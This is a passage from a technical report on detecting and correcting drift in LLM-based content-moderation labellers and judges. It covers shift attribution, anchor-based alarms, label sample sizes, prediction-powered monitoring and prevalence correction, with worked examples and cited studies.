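mix effect = Σ (w′_k − w_k)(a_k + a′_k) / 2

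where w_k is group k's share of items, a_k is the labeller's agreement in that group, and a prime marks the current value. In the worked case this gives a loss of 4.8 points from the mix, leaving 2.7 for the rule.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by measuring the effect of the changed relation between inputs and labels on a mix that both periods share. This mix gives most weight to items that are frequent in both periods. For the three groups here, it would be about 69% hobby posts, 22% arguments and 9% political posts. On that mix, the rule change lowers agreement by 2.4 points. The other 5.1 points of the fall come from moving from the old mix to the shared one and from the shared mix to the current one.

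| Method | Loss from the new mix (points) | Loss from the new rule (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first, then rule | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Rule first, then mix | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Shapley average | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Shared mix | 5.1 | 2.4 |

All four splits are arithmetically correct, but the first is the most useful for deciding what to repair. If the platform updated its prompt so that the labeller followed the new rule as well as it had followed the old one, agreement on today's posts would rise by 3.9 points, from 0.865 to 0.904. The Shapley average treats the two causes more evenly, but nothing the platform could do would recover exactly 2.7 points.

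### What attribution methods assume

Real posts and contracts don't come sorted into groups like the three in the worked case. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish old items from new ones, and they treat the items it can't distinguish as shared. This also identifies new items that have no counterpart in the old data. The method reports losses on those separately, because reweighting can't help and people must collect and label new examples. It needs some labelled items from both periods, and its results depend on which item features the classifier uses.

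*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide a drop in a model's performance among many possible shifts. In one experiment, the researchers removed some older patients from American Midwestern data, trained a model on the rest to predict deaths in intensive care, and tested it on data from the South. They therefore knew that patients' ages would differ between the two datasets. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding data from older Midwestern patients and retraining reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%, which suggests that the diagnosis was useful, although nobody knew age's true share of the increase.

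Their method requires a causal graph, a map of which variables influence which others. They give a simple example in which a change in the inputs and a change in the outcomes cause exactly the same loss. Data alone may not reveal which change occurred, so someone has to know how the data came about.

Investigators also cannot safely assume one cause by default. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites research in which a changed relation between inputs and labels was the main cause of performance losses across many datasets. But Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the loss on tumour images from five hospitals to changes in the images.

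### When reweighting makes the estimate worse

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show what happens when the assumption behind reweighting fails. They used a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel their subscriptions. In one test they increased the share of users who listened little. In another they imitated a database fault that set recorded activity to zero for a random half of users. Both changes make users appear less active, but only the first makes cancellations more common.

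The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score without using any new labels. Besides reweighting, they tried optimal transport, which matches each new record to an old one and uses the old record's label. This assumes that the recorded values have changed but the true outcomes have not. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
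|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when the users had changed. After the database fault, it was less accurate than assuming no change, because it treated active customers with missing records as inactive. When both changes happened at once, neither method was more accurate than assuming no change.

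A moderation pipeline that lost captions could mislead a platform in the same way. Posts would seem to have shifted towards images without text, and reweighting would predict agreement from images that never had captions. Those images might be mostly harmless landscapes, while the lost captions might have contained threats. The platform should therefore check the pipeline before trusting a reweighted figure. Even then, engineers may be unable to tell an internal fault from a hidden change in the outside world, as *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) acknowledges.

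Leest and colleagues excluded changes in how people record labels from their study. Their results are a reason for caution about reweighting, but the study did not test the relabelling step in the worked case.

### Two tracks at Pinterest

Tian and colleagues describe two checks that Pinterest runs on the labeller it uses to measure prevalence. To detect content drift, the team tests the labeller on the newest items in each release of the golden set. If performance drops significantly, the team investigates and may write a new prompt. To check system stability, the team reruns the same model and prompt on the version of the golden set that provided the baseline for the current policy. Because the items and settings are the same, a different result suggests a pipeline bug, a changed software dependency or variation between runs.

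The stability track is a sound test for labeller change. A poor result on the content track is harder to interpret, because Pinterest deliberately adds items unlike those already in its golden set, and these may be harder for the labeller even if live traffic hasn't changed. Having ordinary reviewers label the same new items would help. If they also did worse than usual, the items would probably be difficult for anyone. A random audit would show whether the problem affects live traffic.

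The content track also combines the effects of new material and adversarial adaptation. Tian and colleagues want it to detect labellers that fail on "emerging adversarial trends", but a lower score on new items doesn't show whether people wrote them to get past the labeller.

Fixed data are just as useful when a company replaces a labeller on purpose. *TRACE* (2026) compares an old model with one retrained on newer data by testing both on the original population. In its example, a hospital wants to be sure that the new model is no worse for its existing patients. The method sets an upper limit on any increase in error using three terms, one each for the shift in the data, instability in retraining and failure to generalise. The terms need not add up to the exact increase.

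### An alarm for a changed labeller

A company that reruns its anchors every day will eventually get an alarm by chance alone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem for language models that judge the output of an AI product. When scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

The method keeps a set of anchor items with fixed human scores. After every few live items, the judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor, and the software places an imaginary bet that the gap between the judge's score and the human score has changed. The stake starts at 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. In one of Li's datasets, items have five scores, each of which could move up or down, so the software runs ten series of bets. The chance that any of them reaches 100 without a real change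 is at most 10%, however often someone checks.

A similar monitor tracks the scores of live items. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the live alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. To simulate a silent version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one anchor scored after every five live items, the method detected the switch in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It typically took about 500 items to detect the switch on chatbot answers. With 50 anchors and one scored every 20 items, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

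The method never attributed the effect of the version change to the product, but this was partly because the new model gave higher scores and the live monitor reacts only to lower ones. Li therefore tried a stricter prompt, which lowered the scores. When the method waited up to 300 items for the anchor alarm, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers. When it waited only 50 items, it was wrong in 29 runs instead of 10.

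In half of those 120 runs, the product had become worse at the same time. The method reports only the changed judge in such cases, on the grounds that the live scores can't then be trusted. Li counts that verdict as correct, so in 53 of the 110 correct verdicts the method identified only one of two real causes. After such a verdict, a company would have to repair the judge and then check the product again.

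Li also tested what the paper calls standard industry practice, which is to repeat a significance test at the 5% level after every new observation. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's method.

The method can help a moderation platform separate changes in the labeller from other changes, but it cannot identify which of the three routes caused those other changes. A fall in live scores also doesn't necessarily mean that agreement has fallen, because users may be posting different things. Li's anchors combine all topics, so they are less likely to reveal a change confined to one topic, such as a new model version that treats only political posts differently.

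The method assumes that the anchors' human scores are still right. Li acknowledges that if the human standard changes, the anchor alarm is weaker evidence that the judge is at fault until people relabel the anchors. A judge correctly updated to follow a revised rule would therefore set off the alarm, just as it would fail a test on a frozen calibration set.

### When the human standard moves

Relabelling the anchors shows that human labels have changed but not why. The reviewers may be following a new rule correctly, or they may be tired, newly trained or new to the job. When Meta attributed a rise in measured nudity to better reviewer training, outsiders could not check that explanation.

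A fixed panel of experts can label the anchors under the old rule before the platform announces a new one, then label them under the new rule later without seeing its earlier answers. As with Pinterest's policy delta, having the panel also repeat its labelling under the old rule shows how much of the difference between the two sets of labels is ordinary inconsistency. The panel's labels also provide a standard for the ordinary reviewers. If the reviewers differed from the panel on 15 of 500 items before the change and differ on 40 after it, they have probably drifted or not fully learned the new rule.

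Reviewers' disagreements with the panel may come from tiredness if they are scattered, or from a shared misunderstanding if they fall on the same kinds of post.

The panel can also drift as its members gain experience, discuss difficult cases and leave. People who have learned a new rule may struggle to apply the old one, so the panel should supply its old-rule labels before the change. Pinterest relies on specialists for its reference labels, but Tian and colleagues don't report how consistently those specialists label the same item twice.

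### Several causes at once

A single event can change the inputs, change the rules and lead users to adapt. When a war begins, users post footage and slogans that are new to the labeller. The platform may add an exemption for news reporting and a ban on celebrating attacks, and some users will start to disguise posts that the new ban covers. All of this could happen within a week, so the timing of a fall in agreement won't identify its cause.

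Suppose posts about the war make up 10% of live traffic, and the labeller agrees with experts on 60% of them and 90% of everything else. The war posts lower overall agreement by three points. Reweighting the calibration set can't explain the loss because the set has no posts about the war. Relabelling the old anchors would show how the new rule applies to older material, but not how it applies to posts about the war.

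Experts could label a sample of the war posts under both the old rule and the new one. If the labeller agrees with 75% of the old-rule labels, the rule change accounts for 15 percentage points of its shortfall on these posts, and unfamiliar or disguised content accounts for the other 15. Rewriting the missed posts in plain words and running the labeller again might identify some that it missed because of their wording. This would not show whether the writers were trying to evade the labeller or using the language of their community.

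Some of the fall in agreement has no single cause, even in principle. If users disguise posts only because a new rule bans those posts, the resulting fall required both the rule and the evasion. The platform has to label a sample of the war posts under the current rule whichever cause was larger, so it doesn't need to separate the causes first.

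## How many human labels it takes to notice drift and correct for it

Human labels are the expensive part of monitoring, so it makes sense to start with checks that need none. These checks can detect new kinds of input, sometimes from a few dozen items, but not a change in the labelling rules. Most other questions require hundreds or thousands of fresh labels, depending mainly on how small a change the company wants to detect.

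### What unlabelled items can reveal

One common kind of monitor compares recent texts with older ones. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that the monitoring company Fiddler AI had run in its product for 18 months. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software sorts the older texts into clusters and records the share in each. It then assigns each new text to the nearest old cluster and calculates how much the shares have changed.

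The researchers tested this on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. The results depended heavily on the embedding model. Word2Vec, an older model, generally detected changes poorly. Using more clusters made the monitor more sensitive, but the improvement levelled off at 6 to 10 clusters. With so few clusters, each covers a broad range of material, so a new insult in posts about a familiar subject would probably land in an existing cluster and barely change that cluster's share of the posts.

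Input monitors can also raise false alarms. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that statistical tests on inputs don't measure how well the model performs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from hospital records. The patient data changed after 2017, and monitors that measure the distance between old and new data raised many alarms, even though a model that predicted deaths within 14 days was almost as accurate as before.

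Their own method, D3M, is designed to detect only harmful changes. It generates many slightly different versions of a classifier, all meant to fit the original data about equally well. If these versions disagree with the classifier much more on new items than on old ones, the classifier's labels have probably become less reliable. The next table shows how often D3M detected a real decline in three tests, with its false alarm rate held to 10%.

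| Unlabelled items | Heart disease records | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |

Fifty items are very few, and nobody had to label them. But the results on the heart records varied widely between runs, which probably explains why 20 items did worse than 10. None of the tests involved text. D3M also depends on a specially trained final layer, and Nguyen and colleagues say on the project's website that it does not yet work for models that classify from a prompt, as Pinterest's labeller does.

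No such method can detect a changed rule. Suppose the company with the NDA checker extends its ten-day limit for confirming oral disclosures to thirty days. The next day it receives the same kinds of NDA as before, and the checker gives them the same labels. A monitor that uses only the contracts and the checker's output therefore receives the same data whether or not the rule has changed. Its chance of raising an alarm equals its false alarm rate, however many contracts it processes. The proof behind D3M assumes that the true labelling rule stays the same, so it does not cover this case either.

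When a company announces a new rule, someone can tell the monitoring team. An unrecorded change in how people interpret a rule is more dangerous, because only new human labels can reveal it.

### How many labels a comparison takes

Suppose a company labels a random sample of live items in each of two periods and compares the labeller's agreement with people. It accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall from a₁ to a₂. The number of labels it needs in each period is approximately

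n = 7.85 × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. The last row of the table applies the same formula to recall.

| Change to detect | Human labels in each period |
|---|---|
| Agreement falls from 0.94 to 0.84 | 150 |
| Agreement falls from 0.94 to 0.91 | 1,200 |
| Agreement falls from 0.94 to 0.93 | 9,500 |
| Recall falls from 0.90 to 0.70, with 2% violations | 3,000 |

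Because the formula squares the fall, detecting a one-point fall takes about eight times as many labels as detecting a three-point fall. If the company knows its earlier agreement very precisely, about 550 new labels are enough to detect the three-point fall.

Recall is expensive because only violations count towards it. A random audit of 1,000 posts at 2% prevalence contains about 20 violations. If the labeller catches 14 of them, measured recall is 0.70, with a standard error of

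√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20) ≈ 0.10

The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 0.9. Two audits of this size, one before users adapted and one after, would detect the fall from 0.90 to 0.70 only a little over a third of the time. Detecting it reliably takes about 59 violations in each period, which is where the figure of 3,000 posts comes from. If one post in a thousand were a violation, it would take 59,000 posts.

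Contracts pose a different problem because errors on the same document tend to occur together. The NDA checker makes 95 decisions per contract, so 1,200 decisions come from only 13 contracts. If errors on the same contract have a correlation of 0.05, each decision provides less than a fifth as much information as an independent one, and the company needs about 72 contracts in each period instead of 13. Many legal departments would take months to receive that many NDAs.

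Detecting a changed rule can take far fewer labels, because people can relabel the same items. In the earlier example, a new rule changed 6% of the labels in a calibration set. If experts also reverse 1% of their labels through ordinary inconsistency, relabelling 200 such items would produce about 14 changes, compared with about two if the rule had stayed the same.

### Finding more violations with the same number of labels

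Weighted sampling like Pinterest's shows reviewers more violations, but how much precision it adds depends on where the violations are. Suppose a platform has a million posts and 20,000 of them are violations. A risk model puts 100,000 posts in a high-risk group, which contains 16,000 of the violations. The other 4,000 are among the remaining 900,000 posts.

A plain random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about 20 violations. Instead, the platform samples 500 posts from each group, which gives about 80 violations from the high-risk group and two from the low-risk group. Each high-risk post in the sample then counts as 200 posts and each low-risk post as 1,800, which keeps the estimate right on average.

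The sample contains four times as many violations, but the standard error of estimated prevalence drops only from 0.44 percentage points to 0.31, about as much as it would from doubling the size of a plain random sample. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two or so violations in the low-risk group, since each represents 1,800 posts.

The same caution applies to Pinterest's 6- to 11-fold increase in sampled violations. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling posts by risk score as well as views narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which favours risky posts much more strongly, increased violations to 20% of the sample but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The interval widened because a few low-scoring violations had very large weights and dominated the estimate.

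Adversarial adaptation can remove the gain altogether. Suppose the people behind 6,000 of the 16,000 high-risk violations disguise their posts, so that the risk model places those posts in the low-risk group. The estimate is still right on average, but its standard error rises to 0.44 points, the same as for a plain random sample. Dobi and colleagues found a smaller loss of precision when they made the simulated risk score less accurate. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by up to 63%.

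Weighted sampling measures familiar violations well but is weaker at measuring disguised ones, so the low-risk group should still receive a substantial share of the labels.

### Checking every week

The sample sizes above are for one planned comparison. If nothing has changed, a company that runs independent weekly tests at the 5% level for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. It could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, but each test would then need about 2,600 labels per period, instead of 1,200, to detect the three-point fall.

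A sequential test, like the bets on anchor items described earlier, keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistical software library, illustrates the benefit and the drawback by simulating a customer-service assistant that invents information in 28% of conversations. The alarm threshold is 30%. Each week a model judges 100 conversations and people review 20 of them.

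In a simulation of 50 weeks without any change, computing a fresh confidence interval each week raised four false alarms, while the sequential monitor raised none. In another simulation, the error rate began to climb after about week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The sequential monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. The weekly intervals first raised an alarm in week 10, before anything had changed.

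Each result comes from a single simulated stream. The monitor's settings allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter setting would have delayed the alarm further. The alarm came late partly because the monitor tracks the average rate since the start, which didn't pass 30% until week 25.

### Adding unlabelled items to the audit

The method behind glide's monitor is prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed to get more out of a few human labels. A second model supplies stand-in labels for a large number of unlabelled items, and the human labels correct for its mistakes. For a labeller's disagreement rate, the estimate is

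D̂ = ηM + (H − ηM′)

M is the share of unlabelled items on which the labeller and the second model disagree. M′ is the share of human-labelled items on which they disagree, and H is the share of human-labelled items on which the labeller disagrees with people. η controls how much the unlabelled items count.

Suppose the labeller disagrees with the second model on 8% of 10,000 unlabelled posts. On 500 human-labelled posts, it disagrees with the second model on 9% and with people on 7%. With η = 1, the estimated rate of disagreement with people is 8 + (7 − 9), or 6%. The labeller disagreed with the second model more often on the human-labelled posts, which suggests that these happened to be slightly harder than average, and the formula adjusts for that. The software chooses η from past data and reduces it when the second model is a poor guide.

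The monitor compares the labeller's average error since launch with its error at calibration. It raises an alarm once a lower bound on the live average exceeds an upper bound on the calibration error plus a tolerance. If the true average never exceeds the calibration error by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a limit the company sets. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift and any quality of second model, provided the human-labelled items are a random sample of current traffic. It can therefore still hold after a rule changes, if the reviewers use the new rule. The guarantee limits false alarms but not the time taken to detect real problems.

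Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one human label and 15 unlabelled items at each step, and mostly allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

| Test | Error passed the limit | Prediction-powered alarm | Alarm from human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Answering questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

A monitor that used no human labels raised no alarm during the image test. With one human label per step, adding unlabelled items saved only 30 to 40 human labels out of several hundred. A more capable second model helped more, and on the questions the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the second model and step 509 with a small open model. If the second model misses the same disguised posts as the labeller, unlabelled items will add little information about them, though the false alarm guarantee still holds.

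An average taken since launch is slower to reveal a failure when the labeller has run well for a long time. Suppose its labels differ from people's on 6% of items for 50 weeks and then on 12%, and the company tolerates an increase of two points. The average takes 25 weeks to reach 8%, even before allowing for sampling error. A company that wants to notice sudden failures needs to restart the average at intervals and divide its permitted false alarms among the restarts, or run a separate test on recent items.

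### Correcting the prevalence figure

Model labels are cheap enough to collect in numbers that make sampling error small. With 10,000 to 100,000 of them a day, Pinterest can typically detect a weekly change equal to 5% to 6.5% of a policy's average prevalence. But collecting more model labels does not remove the labeller's own mistakes. The labeller in the running example flags 6.7% of posts when only 2% are violations.

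Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. It starts from the earlier formula for the flagged share q, written here with the false positive rate f in place of 1 − Sp:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)f

Solving for the true prevalence p gives

p = (q − f) / (Se − f)

For the running example, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%, which is correct.

Now suppose a third of violators adapt, as before, and sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.70. The labeller flags 6.3% of posts. If the company still uses the old error rates, the formula gives (0.063 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1.5%. Published prevalence falls by almost a quarter although people are still posting just as many violations. With the new sensitivity, the formula would give 0.013 / 0.65, or 2% again, but measuring that sensitivity requires the large audits described above.

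Even with no drift, the correction needs many labels. It divides by the labeller's informedness, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the result grows with one over the square of informedness. Halving informedness therefore roughly quadruples the variance.

When violations are rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected prevalence comes from estimating the false positive rate. Suppose the company spends 1,000 human labels on a random sample to measure the labeller's error rates. Even with unlimited model labels, the corrected prevalence has a standard error of about 0.82 percentage points. Counting the violations in the same 1,000 posts gives a standard error of 0.44 points. The labeller would need a specificity of about 98.6%, instead of 95%, for the two methods to be equally precise.

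Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a general comparison between correcting a model judge's results and using human labels alone in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In a test based on people's choices between chatbot answers, none of seven model judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

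The correction becomes worthwhile when a company can reuse the error rates, for example to correct a daily figure for several months. The company must then assume that the rates stay the same, so drift is most harmful where the correction saves the most labels.

### Which shift the correction covers

Lee and colleagues insert estimated error rates into Rogan and Gladen's formula and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the live sample and the calibration set. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 200 calibration items. Their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected figure almost never did. On the chatbot comparisons, the intervals also contained the true value as often as intended, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

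Lee and colleagues state in their abstract that the estimator stays unbiased under distribution shift. The result applies to label shift, provided that the labeller's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It doesn't cover new slang that the labeller misses, a changed rule or adversarial adaptation, since all of these can change the error rates. The paper lists the assumption of constant error rates among its limitations. Estimating the error rates from a limited number of items also introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the calibration set grows.

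When known groups, such as short and long posts, have different error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest in a poster correcting each group separately and then averaging. This accounts for changes in the mix of groups, but each group needs enough human-labelled violations and allowed posts of its own.

Lee and colleagues also show that the estimator behind prediction-powered methods becomes biased when prevalence differs between calibration and live data. In the running example, 20% of calibration posts are violations and the labeller flags 22%, so the method would subtract two percentage points from every later flag rate. On live traffic, where 2% of posts are violations, it would estimate 4.7%. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using human labels from current traffic at every step. The two papers are therefore compatible, but a company should not apply a prediction-powered correction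 with labels from an old calibration set.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change detectable in the metric. The labeller in the running example has a false positive rate of 5% and a measured prevalence of 6.7%, which puts it far past the first limit.

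The first limit is reasonable for a labeller with 90% recall. If its false positive rate is a tenth of measured prevalence, the false positives almost exactly offset the violations it misses. At 2% prevalence and a false positive rate of 0.2%, the uncorrected prevalence estimate is 2.0%. But if recall then fell to 70%, the estimate would drop to 1.6% without any change in what people posted. Pinterest's regular human validation could reveal the fall in recall if the reviewers recognise the disguised posts.

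Dobi and colleagues treat unexpected rises in prevalence as suspect until the team has rerun the labeller on the same posts and experts have checked the most influential ones. Evasion makes measured prevalence fall, so a company should investigate unexpected falls just as carefully.

### Repairs and the return of the guarantee

The original agreement guarantee applies to items like those in the calibration set, labelled under the same rule by the same labeller. The work needed to restore the guarantee depends on which of these has changed.

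If the labeller has changed, the company can restore the guarantee immediately by going back to the earlier version. If that version is no longer available, the company can run the new one on the calibration items and choose a new threshold. Neither repair needs new human labels, as long as the calibration items and the rule are still current.

When the proportions of known groups change, the company can use its existing labels to set a separate threshold for each group. If disagreement is below 5% in every group, it is below 5% in any mixture of them, so it will stay below 5% if the proportions change again. This requires enough calibration items in each group.

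A new group needs its own human labels. To show with 95% confidence that disagreement is at most 5%, the company needs labels on at least 59 accepted items, even if the labeller makes no mistakes on them. If the true disagreement rate is 4%, it needs about 1,200 for a roughly even chance of passing. Until it has enough labels, the company can send the whole group to people and keep the guarantee for everything else, if its software can identify the new group's items.

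After a rule change, people have to relabel the affected items. For the supplier that raised its liability cap, this meant relabelling 30 of 200 contracts, or none if the calibration set recorded the caps. The company then updates the labeller and chooses the threshold again, because the new prompt may have changed the confidence scores. It should choose the threshold using items that nobody consulted while writing the prompt. The guarantee holds again once a random sample of current items, labelled under the new rule, passes the test.

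If the company has stored the rule version with every label, it can also tell which older samples to relabel. Pinterest periodically relabels such samples, a practice called backfilling, to keep its trends comparable.

Backfilling mostly uses computing power. Pinterest's prompt has about 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for the policy and 400 for each image, and the reply has at most 100. Relabelling 30 days of items at 50,000 a day would take about 5 billion tokens, though reusing the processed policy text would reduce the computation. The company still needs human labels to measure the labeller's error rates under the new rule, and it cannot relabel posts it has already deleted.

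Adversarial adaptation requires the most human labels over time. In the running example, only about one passed post in 200 is a disguised violation, so reviewers would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen passed posts to find 50 examples. Once they have found a few, they can find more much faster by searching for similar posts. Those posts help to improve the labeller, but the company can't use them to estimate how many violations the labeller misses because they are not a random sample. After the repair, a fresh random calibration sample restores the guarantee only until people find another disguise.

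The guarantee can also hold while the labeller gets much worse at catching violations. If the system in the running example accepts every label, overall disagreement after adaptation is 5.5%, which is still within a company's 6% limit. The company also needs a separate limit on missed violations, and has to keep auditing passed posts at random for as long as it uses the labeller.
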